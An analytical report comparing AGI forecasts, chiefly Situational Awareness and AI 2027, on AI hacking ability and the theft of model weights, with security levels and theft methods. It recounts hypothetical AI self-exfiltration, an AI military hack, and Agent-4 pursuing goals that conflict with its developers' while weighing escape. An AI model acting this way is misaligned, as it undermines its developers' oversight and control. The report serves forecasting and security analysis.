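# AI Hacking and Model Theft in AGI Scenario Forecasts, Compared with Events to December 2026

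## What a scenario forecast is, and the security terms it uses

Between 2024 and early 2026, several researchers and essayists published accounts of how and when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. AGI here means AI that matches top human experts at almost any mental task. Two events recur in these accounts: AI becomes better than the best human hackers at breaking into computers, and a rival state steals a leading model. This report compares when the writers expected these events with what has happened since.

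The two texts with the most checkable claims are *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*. *Situational Awareness*, an essay series published in June 2024 by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, warned that AI labs could not keep their secrets from Chinese spies. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a story that gives dates for its events. In it, AI overtakes top human teams on longer and longer hacking tasks during 2026 and 2027, and China steals the best American model in early 2027. As of early December 2026, events can mostly test only the steps that lead up to the theft.

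### One path among many

A scenario forecast is a dated story about the future that its authors offer as a prediction of one likely course. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) write that their goal is predictive accuracy, and also that they depict "one of many possible futures". These statements are compatible, but together they amount to a weaker claim than a reader might assume.

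The more detail a scenario includes, the less likely it is to come true in full. If a story has five turning points, and each has a 70% chance of going as written provided the earlier ones did, the chance that all five do is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%. Readers who ask only whether the whole story came true will reject nearly every detailed forecast, including good ones, so it is fairer to check the claims one at a time.

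Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that specific statements are less likely to be true than vague ones but give other people something to disagree with. His example of an improbable detail was the particular goal the story gives its AI, which he recalled the team rating as perhaps 10% or 20% likely. On the larger points, such as government involvement and whether the AI would turn out to have goals its developers never intended, the team tried to write what it thought most likely.

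The way *AI 2027* was written also distorts its forecast. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. Picking the most likely next event at every step makes the story too uneventful. Lifland's example was a 3% chance each month of some very strange event. The best guess for any single month is that nothing strange happens, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or 52%. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few surprises. A quiet month in *AI 2027* is therefore weak evidence that the team expected that month to be quiet.

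### The most likely year and the median year

The mode of a forecast is the single most likely year. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. When something might come soon but might also take decades, the median falls later than the mode. These invented numbers show the gap:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Years 6–10 | Later or never |
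|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in this period | 10% | 22% | 16% | 12% | 10% | 18% | 12% |
| Chance by the end of it | 10% | 32% | 48% | 60% | 70% | 88% | – |

The mode is Year 2 and the median is Year 4. Someone with these beliefs could honestly set a story in Year 2 while thinking there is a 68% chance that the event happens later or never.

*AI 2027* kept its date even though its lead author's median forecast for AGI had moved later by publication. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, posted in January 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario, reports that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when drafting began in early 2024. By publication his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Scott Alexander, a co-author, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 because it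 was still Kokotajlo's mode, the single year he thought most likely, and because changing it would be annoying. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which leaves roughly a four in five chance that things go more slowly. Readers couldn't learn any of this from the title, and the team added a clarifying note to the foreword only in November 2025.

Newspapers then compared the old mode with the output of a new model run on median settings, and so overstated how far the forecasters had moved. By January 2026, the medians had moved to December 2030 for Kokotajlo and January 2035 for Lifland. They have since moved earlier again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human research team will likely arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. That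 milestone differs from AGI, so the November forecast cannot be compared directly with the January medians.

### What a rival can take

A rival who wants what a lab has built can go after the model weights, the algorithmic secrets or the model's answers.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, stored as a file. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, singled them out for protection because they are the product of all the computing power, data and methods used in training. It cited a reported cost of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4, and estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Anyone who copies the file avoids the training cost and can run the model without usage rules or monitoring. The file is large, however. RAND put the leading models of 2024 in the terabytes, and *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025),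 a supplement to *AI 2027*, assumed 2 terabytes for late 2024 and 8 for late 2026.

Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods a developer uses to train its models. Some run to tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit into a few sentences. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up to the 2024 report, gives as an example of a short one the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The mechanism is compact enough that an overheard phone call could have revealed it. Dean measures theft in units of one kilobyte, a paragraph of perhaps 170 words, taken from the ten most useful kilobytes a lab produced in the past month.

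Two terabytes of weights is two billion times the size of a one-kilobyte paragraph describing a secret. (Dean's text has "around a million", apparently a slip.) Transferring the weights at 100 megabits a second would take almost two days, so limits on outgoing traffic are the natural defence for them. Those limits do very little to protect secrets, because someone can memorize the paragraph, and Dean estimated that around 1,000 employees at a leading US lab had fairly broad access to such material.

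Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that stolen weights give a thief a model that is usable immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. A stolen method helps only a thief who already has the chips, data and engineers to train models. Weights can also reveal part of the method that produced them.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers do it with their own models to make cheaper versions. A rival can also do it without access to the weights, by sending questions to the ordinary paid service and collecting the replies. A million answers of 750 words each would take up four or five gigabytes, far more than a secret and far less than a weights file. The resulting model only imitates the original, and the rival still needs a model to train. RAND's 2024 report nonetheless listed distillation as an attack route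 because it covered imitating models as well as stealing them.

Counting all three together as "stolen models" is misleading, partly because victims detect them in different ways. Mass questioning leaves a trail in the developer's account records, and a transfer of terabytes may show up in network traffic, but a spoken secret may leave no trace. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed also said that the public never learned of the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew about. A lack of reported weight theft is therefore some evidence that none has occurred, but not strong evidence.

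### Attackers and security levels

RAND's 2024 report sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which is the protection a lab would need to stop attackers in that class.

| Attacker class | Typical actors | Team size | Duration | Budget | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
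| OC1 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | 1 person, limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | 1 capable person | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | 10 experienced people, or an insider | Months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | State-sponsored groups, intelligence agencies | 100 people | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
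| OC5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

Attackers' budgets rise tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5, so the move from SL4 to SL5 is much harder than the numbering suggests. RAND is also more cautious about SL5. It says a lab at SL4 "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, but only that someone "could plausibly" claim as much for SL5. OC3 includes both a disgruntled researcher with a badge and a criminal gang without one. The two need different defences, but RAND put them together because stopping either takes a similar investment.

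For *AI 2027*, Dean made the levels stricter and split them into separate scales for weights and secrets. A lab reaches a given level for weights if it has a 95% chance of defeating an attempt, by an attacker of the matching class, to steal them in under two months. The same lab can score lower for secrets. At 95%, a lab that faces fourteen independent attempts is more likely than not to lose its weights at least once. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, though an AI lab would be only one target among many.

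The scale measures attackers in people, months and dollars, which makes it hard to apply to AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves). This gap matters more now than it did in 2024, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged in August 2026 that it was unclear where agents fit. An agent that did the work of ten specialists for $1,000 would belong to OC1 by budget and OC3 by skill.

### Three claims about AI hacking

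A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it, so called because they have had zero days to do so. Many successful attacks instead exploit old flaws in software that the owner never updated.

A capture-the-flag task is a hacking exercise in which contestants attack a deliberately vulnerable program or system to find a hidden string, the "flag". Submitting the flag proves that the attack worked. AI developers and evaluators like the format because it is easy to score. *AI 2027* started its hacking forecast from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 such tasks from four professional-level competitions. The fastest human solve times range from two minutes to 25 hours, depending on the task. Real intrusions are usually harder because an intruder, unlike a contestant, doesn't know whether a solution exists or what it would look like. Dean adjusted his forecast for this difference.

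"AI can hack" may mean any of three things, and writers often slide from one to another.

Assistance means AI helps a human hacker. The person picks the target and decides each step, while the model writes code, drafts a deceptive email or explains an unfamiliar system. Researchers test for it by comparing what the same people achieve with and without the AI.

Autonomy means that an AI runs an operation with a person stepping in at only a few points. The model itself finds a way into the network, moves through it and copies data. Evidence of autonomy has to be a record of which decisions the AI made and which a person made. An autonomous agent need not be highly skilled. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged that exposed passwords and misconfigured systems give even OC1 attackers a way in, so a mediocre agent working alone could do a lot of damage by trying thousands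 of targets.

Superiority means that AI outperforms the best human teams on the same tasks at no greater cost. It does not imply autonomy either, because a model might find zero-days faster than any human team while people still decide where to use them. A high capture-the-flag score supports superiority only if strong human teams attempted the same tasks and the comparison includes the cost of the AI's attempts.

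Whether an AI outperforms humans at hacking also depends on the length of the task. Dean's main measure, the hacking horizon, is the time T at which an AI solves half of the hacking tasks that take a top five-person team time T. An AI could beat such a team on hour-long tasks and still fail at month-long ones, so a date for "superhuman hacking" is incomplete without a task length.

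## Situational Awareness (2024) on espionage against AI labs

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, until the company fired him in April 2024. He says he wrote a memo about OpenAI's poor security, showed it to the board after a major security incident, and received a reprimand from the company for doing so. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking information. The blogger Zvi summarised Aschenbrenner's account in *OpenAI #8* and warned that it was only one side.

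Aschenbrenner (2024) published *Situational Awareness* two months after the firing. He launched an investment fund alongside it, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Fortune (2025) put the fund at $1.5 billion in October 2025. He therefore stands to gain if investors adopt his view of how fast AI will advance. He lists his sources in the front matter as public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip". His security chapter, "Lock Down the Labs", draws on all of these.

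### From an AGI date to a security deadline

The chapter's urgency comes from a forecast earlier in the series. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner calls it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI will be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which is what he means by AGI. He reached that date by extending trends in "effective compute", the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Each factor had been growing about threefold a year, or half an order of magnitude, so together they would grow about 10,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4.

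His headline figure is larger, roughly 100,000-fold, which would match the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The extra factor of ten requires a computing cluster costing $100 billion or more by the end of 2027. He called that plausible, and a cluster costing tens of billions very likely. He also expected large gains from "unhobbling", such as giving models tools and time to think. He conceded that the error bars were large, mainly because labs were running out of internet text to train on. In *V. Parting Thoughts*, he described the series as the "single most likely scenario", so 2027 is closer to a mode than a median.

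*Situational Awareness* argued that if AGI was three or four years away, labs had to start securing their model weights at once. A rival could steal a model just by copying its weights file, and protecting that file from a determined state would take new hardware and a different data centre design. Aschenbrenner thought this would probably take many years, because engineers would need several rounds of building and testing to get it right. Labs that started late would have to choose between building superintelligence (AI vastly smarter than people) that China could steal and pausing until the security was ready, in which case they might lose their lead.

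Aschenbrenner set an earlier deadline for protecting algorithmic secrets than for protecting model weights. He thought stealing GPT-4's weights would not have helped China much, because the model would soon be obsolete and China would still not know how to build a better one. But he wrote that the labs were already developing the methods that would overcome the shortage of training text, such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and synthetic data.

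Aschenbrenner valued these secrets by the computing power they save. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a two-year lead is equivalent to having about ten times as much hardware, and a four-year lead about a hundred times. He estimated that US export controls made computing perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese labs, so a year's worth of leaked methods would roughly cancel the effect of the controls. He assumed that the leading labs' methods would stay private and that freely available models would fall behind. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* later graded this forecast as a miss.

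In a footnote to *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner responds to people who doubt that stolen methods are worth so much because training a large model also takes practical know-how that engineers can't write down. He writes that Chinese labs already know how to run large training jobs and would lack the recipe on top, which someone could pass on in a one-hour call. This is a reasonable answer for self-contained tricks, but it works less well for a method whose success depends on thousands of lines of supporting code.

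Aschenbrenner wanted labs to improve security in two stages. They could first copy secretive trading firms, which keep their strategies private even though an employee could give one away in an hour's conversation. He guessed that only dozens of people at a lab needed the full details of any one breakthrough, so the company could vet and monitor them closely. He thought these measures would probably be enough against ordinary industrial espionage. Once China made AI its top intelligence priority, labs would need the government's help, including data centres cut off from outside networks, military-grade guards, security clearances for researchers and regular test attacks by the National Security Agency. The same protection would have to cover the machines that run finished models, because they also hold the weights.

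This plan depends on China not yet having made that decision. Aschenbrenner thought that China had not and that labs only needed to stay ahead of the spying they actually faced. He still expected the labs to lose their secrets soon, because he thought their defences were too weak to stop even ordinary espionage.

### The dated claims

| Claim | Date Aschenbrenner gives |
|---|---|
| Labs develop the key breakthroughs for AGI and leak them to China | Within 12 to 24 months, so by June 2025 to June 2026 |
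| Washington seriously considers a Manhattan Project for AGI | Around 2026 or 2027 |
| A government AGI project is under way | Late 2026 to 2028 |
| AI research by AI sets off an "intelligence explosion" | Between 2027 and 2029 |
| Superintelligence exists | 2028 at the earliest, and by 2030 |
| A rival steals the weights of an automated AI researcher | None, but the danger peaks just before the intelligence explosion |

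*Situational Awareness* makes the leak claim in two strengths. In one passage the labs "will leak" the breakthroughs, and in another they "may well" do so unless security improves. The first is a forecast, and the second is a warning that could prevent the leaks if people act on it. Both assume that the key breakthroughs would come within the same two years, which ended in June 2026. The lack of a public case doesn't settle the claim, because people can pass on such secrets by word of mouth.

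The worst case Aschenbrenner describes is that China steals the weights of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems take over AI research and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. China could then start an intelligence explosion of its own, even if it had previously been far behind. The US would lose its lead, and both countries would have reason to skip safety precautions. He writes that this possibility, perhaps more than any other, keeps him up at night.

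A thief would also need enough chips to run the stolen model. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner calculates that a US lab could run the equivalent of about 100 million human researchers, assuming it has tens of millions of chips, each as powerful as an Nvidia A100, and sets half aside for experiments. A thief with a tenth of the chips could run about a tenth of the researchers and would have less computing power for testing their ideas. The worst case therefore depends on China having a comparable number of chips as well as the weights. Aschenbrenner thought it could, because Chinese factories seemed able to make adequate chips at two or three times the cost, and China builds power stations much faster than the US.

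### The evidence for weak security

The best-documented theft in the chapter is that of AI code from Google, for which US authorities arrested a Chinese national in early 2024. According to the indictment, he pasted text from source files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The material apparently included designs for a Google AI chip. Aschenbrenner says the man came under suspicion only after he started companies in China.

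The case shows that an insider could take valuable text from the AI lab that Aschenbrenner considered best defended. It is much weaker evidence that an insider could steal weights, because a file of several terabytes is too large to paste into a notes application. The passage he quotes from the indictment also does not show that a government directed the theft. His remark that the case was probably "the tip of the iceberg" is a guess.

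Aschenbrenner's best evidence on the security of model weights comes from Google DeepMind. The company's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how it plans to handle dangerous capabilities, has security levels from 0 to 4, and he reports that the company placed itself at 0. DeepMind also mapped its levels to RAND's, and he inferred from this mapping that a lab would need roughly level 1.5 to defend against well-resourced criminals or terrorists, level 3 against North Korea, and level 4 to have even a chance against the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

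A company has little reason to understate its own security, so this is better evidence than rumour. But it describes mid-2024, when, by Aschenbrenner's account, the weights were not yet worth much to China. To conclude that AGI weights would also be unprotected, he has to show that labs could not improve their security in time. He gives engineering reasons why they could not, but no schedule.

*Situational Awareness* lists about fifteen past espionage and hacking operations. Attackers have broken into iPhones with only a phone number, modified Google's source code, and entered an atomic weapons programme whose computers had no outside connection. The list is good evidence that attackers sometimes breach well-defended targets, but it doesn't show how often, because it leaves out failed attempts. It attributes the operations to nation states "or less advanced actors", so readers can't tell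 which of them required a state's resources.

Some of the victims on the list were governments, including the US government, which had 22 million security clearance files stolen. This counts against Aschenbrenner's proposal that the same government protect AI. He admits that its record is imperfect, but argues that only the government can subject employees to intense vetting, threaten leakers with prison and draw on the expertise of the intelligence agencies.

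The historical example in *Situational Awareness* has a similar weakness. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish measurements showing that graphite could work in a reactor. German scientists had made a faulty measurement of their own and, with no published result to check it against, turned to heavy water instead. But Soviet spies later obtained designs from the Manhattan Project, so a secret government programme can leak too.

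The claim that private companies can't protect AGI weights comes from an unnamed "high-level security expert". This person estimated that China could probably steal the weights if it made them its first priority, even after a private crash programme, and that only something like a government project could bring the chance below 10%. Aschenbrenner gives no method for the estimate, so readers can't check it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that broadly supports it, which is that stopping well-resourced states from stealing weights may be impossible without government help.

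Much of the rest is anecdote. Aschenbrenner writes that people discuss secrets at San Francisco parties and that passers-by can read them through office windows. Friends told him that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed nearly everyone named on a Google AI paper to offer them senior jobs. If so, that was recruitment, which is usually legal but can move secrets as effectively as spying. He also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who said he assumed that China was downloading every American lab's research each night. A year later, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) described all the frontier labs as "almost certainly" penetrated by China. It also called Aschenbrenner's essay influential, so its agreement is not clearly independent support.

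### AI as the attacker

In "Lock Down the Labs", Aschenbrenner describes spies, human hackers and disloyal employees stealing AI from the companies that develop it. He does not suggest there that China would use AI to break in. He describes AI as an attacker in other chapters, nearly always in connection with superintelligence.

*II. From AGI to Superintelligence* suggests that a "superhuman hacking scheme" might disable an enemy's armed forces, and says that superintelligent systems could break into any undefended military, election or television system. According to *The Free World Must Prevail*, the first superintelligences might be able to shut down the armed forces of a country that had no superintelligence, even before they were widely used. In *IIIc. Superalignment*, the AI acts against its developers, copying itself out of their data centre (self-exfiltration) and starting to hack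 the military.

*Situational Awareness* gives no year for any of these events, though a range of about 2028 to 2030 can be inferred from its dates for superintelligence. It also does not specify when AI will outperform the best human hackers, or on what kind of task, so it contains no separate forecast of hacking skill to compare with test results.

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner expects a frightening demonstration of AI to help persuade Washington to act. It might be AI helping novices to make biological weapons, AI "autonomously hacking critical systems", or something else entirely. He mentions this just before describing a change of mood in Washington around 2026 or 2027, so the passage could be read as implying an earlier date for autonomous hacking. It is a weak forecast, since hacking is only one of the possibilities and he ties none of them to a year. He also thinks the discovery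 of Chinese spies inside the labs is fairly likely to help trigger the government project.

### His answers to two objections

One objection to strict security is that it would slow American labs down. Aschenbrenner agrees that it would, and sees this as a collective action problem. He argues that a lab accepting a 10% slowdown alone would fall behind its competitors, but if every lab accepted it, the country would still advance at 90% of its former speed and keep its discoveries, instead of immediately losing them all to Chinese theft.

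That comparison is too stark, since real security would stop some leaks and miss others, but his conclusion does not depend on it. A 10% slowdown over two years loses about ten weeks of progress, so the measures are worthwhile if they delay a rival by more than ten weeks. He also argues that the government will eventually impose strict security, and that labs will lose less time if they introduce it gradually. This argument works only if he is right that the government will intervene.

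Other critics say the US could lose its secrets and still win by moving faster. Aschenbrenner doubts this, because China might build larger computing clusters and take fewer precautions. He adds that even a narrow American win would be dangerous, because a lab with a lead of one or two months could not stop for six months to solve a safety problem, as a lab with a lead of one or two years could. Weak security would also expose the secrets to Russia, Iran and North Korea. The safety argument is the stronger part of his answer, since it holds even if China never catches up.

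### If AGI comes later

In August 2024, Lawfare, a US publication on national security law and policy, published *AI Timelines and National Security*, a detailed critique of Aschenbrenner's timeline. Kannegieter (2024) argued that AGI by 2027 depended on several leaps of faith. He disputed Aschenbrenner's comparison of GPT-4 to a bright high-school student, because students don't invent court cases for a legal brief, as models have. He added that models seemed to match patterns rather than reason, that high-quality public training text might run out around 2028, and that nobody had a cure for hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. He also objected that Aschenbrenner gave his confident claims more prominence than his caveats.

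Much of Kannegieter's evidence concerned what models could do in mid-2024. The best score on ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, was 43%, against a human average of 84%, and GPT-4 got fewer than one in ten calculations right once the numbers reached five digits. Later models have beaten those scores, so the scores no longer count against an early date. His point about policy does not depend on them. He argued that leaders who believe a decisive race will end within three years can justify almost anything, including nationalising labs or shutting out foreign researchers, while another decade would allow time for safety research and for building trust between governments.

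Kannegieter did not dispute Aschenbrenner's claims about espionage, several of which don't depend on when AGI arrives. Model weights are a file that a thief can copy. DeepMind rated its own security at the lowest level in 2024. A lab that pays for strong protection when its competitors don't puts itself at a disadvantage.

The later AGI arrives, the later labs can start securing their weights. If security against state hackers took five years to build, to use an illustrative figure, labs should have started in 2022 for AGI in 2027, but could wait until 2032 for AGI in 2037. The theft of an automated researcher would be as dangerous in 2037 as in 2027, provided the intelligence explosion were still fast.

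Longer AGI timelines would weaken the 12-to-24-month claim most. Aschenbrenner called the coming leak irreversible because he believed the labs were then inventing the methods that would produce AGI. If AGI takes another decade, researchers will probably publish, rediscover or replace many of those methods before it arrives, and China will have had longer to develop its own.

But slower progress could also make a stolen method more valuable while it remains useful. Aschenbrenner expected that, if AGI had not arrived by the early 2030s, progress would become a "slow slog" because spending on computing could not keep rising so fast. A method that makes training ten times more efficient saves a rival one year when effective compute grows tenfold a year, but more than three years when it only doubles each year.

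## The hacking and weight-theft storyline of AI 2027

AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, sets the theft of an AI model in February 2027 and describes who carries it out, how long it takes and what China does with the stolen model. Aschenbrenner gave no date for the theft he feared most.

*AI 2027* has five authors. Kokotajlo foresaw sweeping US controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million in a shorter scenario he wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy and had done safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Dean was a computer science student at Harvard. Alexander rewrote the team's material in a livelier style.

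AI 2027 also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-playing games in which people act out a crisis as governments or companies) and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of AI governance experts and dozens of technical experts. Such exercises are good at exposing steps that no government would take, but much worse at showing how likely a step is. AI 2027 gives no probability for the theft.

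AI 2027 gives 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, with somewhat later medians. Another caveat matters more for the theft, which happens in February 2027. AI 2027 describes its forecast as much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, because until then it mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From early 2027, AI greatly speeds up AI research in the story, and AI 2027 considers it plausible that the year's progress could be up to five times slower or faster.

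The later medians also suggest a later theft. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The story places a similar milestone in March 2027, a month after the theft. If the theft kept its place in the sequence, someone who shared Kokotajlo's updated median would have expected it around the middle of 2028.

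### Hacking and theft, month by month

The story follows two fictional companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent. OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its competitors, and its successive models are called Agent-1 to Agent-5. The story branches into two endings in October 2027.

| Date | Section of the story | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | "The World's Most Expensive AI" | Agent-1 is a good hacker |
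| Early 2026 | "Coding Automation" | Agent-1 scores 85% on Cybench. OpenBrain's security is at SL2 |
| Mid 2026 | "China Wakes Up" | OpenBrain reaches SL3. China steps up its plans to steal the weights |
| Late 2026 | "AI Takes Some Jobs" | The US Department of Defense hires OpenBrain for cyber work, among other things |
| January 2027 | "Agent-2 Never Finishes Learning" | Tests suggest that Agent-2 could hack into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection |
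| February 2027 | "China Steals Agent-2" | Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers but can run as thousands of copies. China steals its weights, and US cyberattacks on DeepCent fail |
| May 2027 | "National Security" | OpenBrain has made a repeat of the theft much slower. One spy still passes secrets to Beijing |
| August 2027 | "The Geopolitics of Superintelligence" | US officials fear that a six-month lead in AI could leave a country defenceless against cyberattack |
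| September 2027 | "Agent-4, the Superhuman AI Researcher" | Agent-4 is a superhuman hacker and runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity |
| November 2027, race ending | "Superhuman Politicking" | Agent-5 offers the US untraceable cyberattacks on China |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | "A US-China Deal?" | OpenBrain is at SL4 to SL5. Cyberattacks slow DeepCent by about 25% |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | "Superhuman Capabilities, Superhuman Advice" | Cyberattacks slow China by 40% |

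In AI 2027, Agent-1 learns to hack, without OpenBrain intending it, from the same training that teaches it to write code and browse the web. If this is right, a developer can't easily build a capable programmer without also building a capable hacker, and has to rely on training the model to refuse malicious requests. OpenBrain assures the government that it has trained Agent-1 to refuse them.

AI 2027 makes its most precise claim about hacking skill in its early 2026 entry. A footnote in the original edition equates a score of 85% on Cybench with matching a top professional team on hacking tasks that take such a team four hours. A year later, Agent-2 is still slightly worse than the best individual humans. The Pentagon nonetheless regards it as a critical advantage, because thousands of copies can look for weaknesses at once and exploit them faster than defenders can respond. Agent-4, in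 September 2027, is the first AI to outperform the best people outright.

The January 2027 claim is about self-exfiltration. OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and replicate outside the company, but not that it would want to, and AI 2027 expresses doubt about how well it would do over several weeks. No model escapes in either ending, not even Agent-4, whose goals conflict with its developers'. AI 2027 judges that such an AI would lose more than it gained by escaping, since people would eventually notice, and an AI that stays gets to design its successor. It lists reasons this judgment could be wrong, including that the AI might find it hard to give a successor its own goals.

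### Why China waits

By mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent is roughly six months behind OpenBrain. China's leader commits to a national AI effort and starts merging the country's AI research under DeepCent. Chinese spies already steal algorithmic secrets constantly, but the model weights are harder to get. China's hackers think they could steal them with help from spies, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. China's leaders therefore have to choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model, when OpenBrain's security may be too strong.

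A rough calculation with the story's figures shows why a thief could gain more by waiting for Agent-2 than by stealing Agent-1. Agent-1 makes algorithmic research about 1.5 times as fast, so a thief who took it at the start of July 2026 would gain half a month of extra progress every month, or nine months' worth by the end of 2027. Agent-2 makes research three times as fast, so a thief who took it at the start of February 2027 would gain two extra months every month, or 22 by the same date. On these figures, waiting gives a larger expected gain even if it halves the chance of success. The calculation leaves out the help China gets from its own models and the time it needs to get a stolen one running.

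Agent-2 also differs from Agent-1 as a target because OpenBrain sells access to Agent-1 but keeps Agent-2 for internal use. A rival therefore can't learn from Agent-2 by paying to query it.

### How the theft works

The theft of Agent-2's weights in AI 2027 depends heavily on people. By early 2027, Chinese intelligence has had sources inside OpenBrain for years. The main text mentions "legions" of spies, while a footnote in the original edition places several in the secret project, often people whom China can coerce because they have family there. An insider with administrator rights, who may be willing, coerced or unaware, gives access to servers running Agent-2 to the attackers, who copy the weights in about 25 parts from separate machines, slowly enough to avoid a large jump in traffic. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours.

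AI 2027 calls the theft a "smash and grab", meaning that it relies more on speed than on staying hidden. A copy of Agent-1 monitoring OpenBrain's network detects an unusual transfer, and the company alerts the White House. In the scenario's technical note, however, the attackers fool the live monitoring or switch it off, which is hard to reconcile with the detection unless the alarm comes after most of the file has left the network.

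AI 2027 now makes the theft slightly harder than it did at publication. In the April 2025 text, the insider's access was enough to get around the encryption protecting the weights. In the current version, the attackers also need a separate technical attack to obtain the keys.

The theft is plausible mainly because OpenBrain's security is too weak for its attacker. SL3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and lone insiders, not a state's best hackers working with an insider. About 150 of OpenBrain's roughly 3,000 staff work on security, and in early 2026 the company mostly prevents them from adopting measures that would slow research. Aschenbrenner described the same commercial pressure.

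In AI 2027, human spies and hackers steal the weights, and the only AI involved is the one that raises the alarm. The forecasts of AI hacking and weight theft are therefore largely separate, although they appear in the same chapter. China could steal a model this way even if AI fell well short of the predicted hacking skill, and AI could become an excellent hacker without any lab losing its weights.

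### What China gains

The President responds to the theft with cyberattacks meant to sabotage DeepCent. The attacks do no serious immediate damage because China has moved 40% of its AI computing power to a site beside a nuclear power plant and cut that site off from outside networks. The United States and China both move military forces around Taiwan. Russia has also been trying to steal Agent-2, but it started too late and had spies in the wrong places.

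AI 2027 doesn't say whether Agent-2 takes part in the American attacks. Either way, it assumes that a sufficiently isolated site can withstand the best attackers of early 2027. OpenBrain could isolate itself too, but its data centres have to exchange weights during training, and closing those links would delay its research. After the theft, it closes most of its outside connections and adds more monitoring and another layer of encryption to the ones it needs for training.

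DeepCent takes about a month to get its mixed collection of chips working nearly as efficiently as American ones, with help from the stolen Agent-2. By August 2027 it is two months behind OpenBrain, down from six months in mid-2026. Measured in research, though, the gap has grown. OpenBrain's algorithmic progress runs at 10 times its speed without AI help in June and 25 times in August, so a two-month lead equals between 20 and 50 months of unaided work. The six-month lead of mid-2026 equaled less than a year. China loses ground despite having a top American model, mainly because it lacks chips.

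The theft matters more to the plot than to China's prospects. That autumn, when OpenBrain's safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4, the main argument against stopping is that DeepCent is only two months behind.

### From the August fears to the two endings

In August 2027 defence officials worry that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, or become so skilled at cyberwarfare that a country six months behind would be "blind and defenseless". A smaller group plans for an AI that goes rogue, and worries mainly that it might escape and ally with a foreign power for protection. Wiretaps on OpenBrain employees catch the last Chinese spy, who has already passed on the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. In Beijing the doves suggest another attempt to steal weights, perhaps by getting people into a data centre, while the hawks want to move against Taiwan.

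A month later OpenBrain has put Agent-4 in charge of its network security. Some copies watch for intruders, others attack the network to find flaws, and others fix them. This makes sense as a defence against China, but the company now relies for protection on the model it has most reason to distrust. In October a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story branches on their decision.

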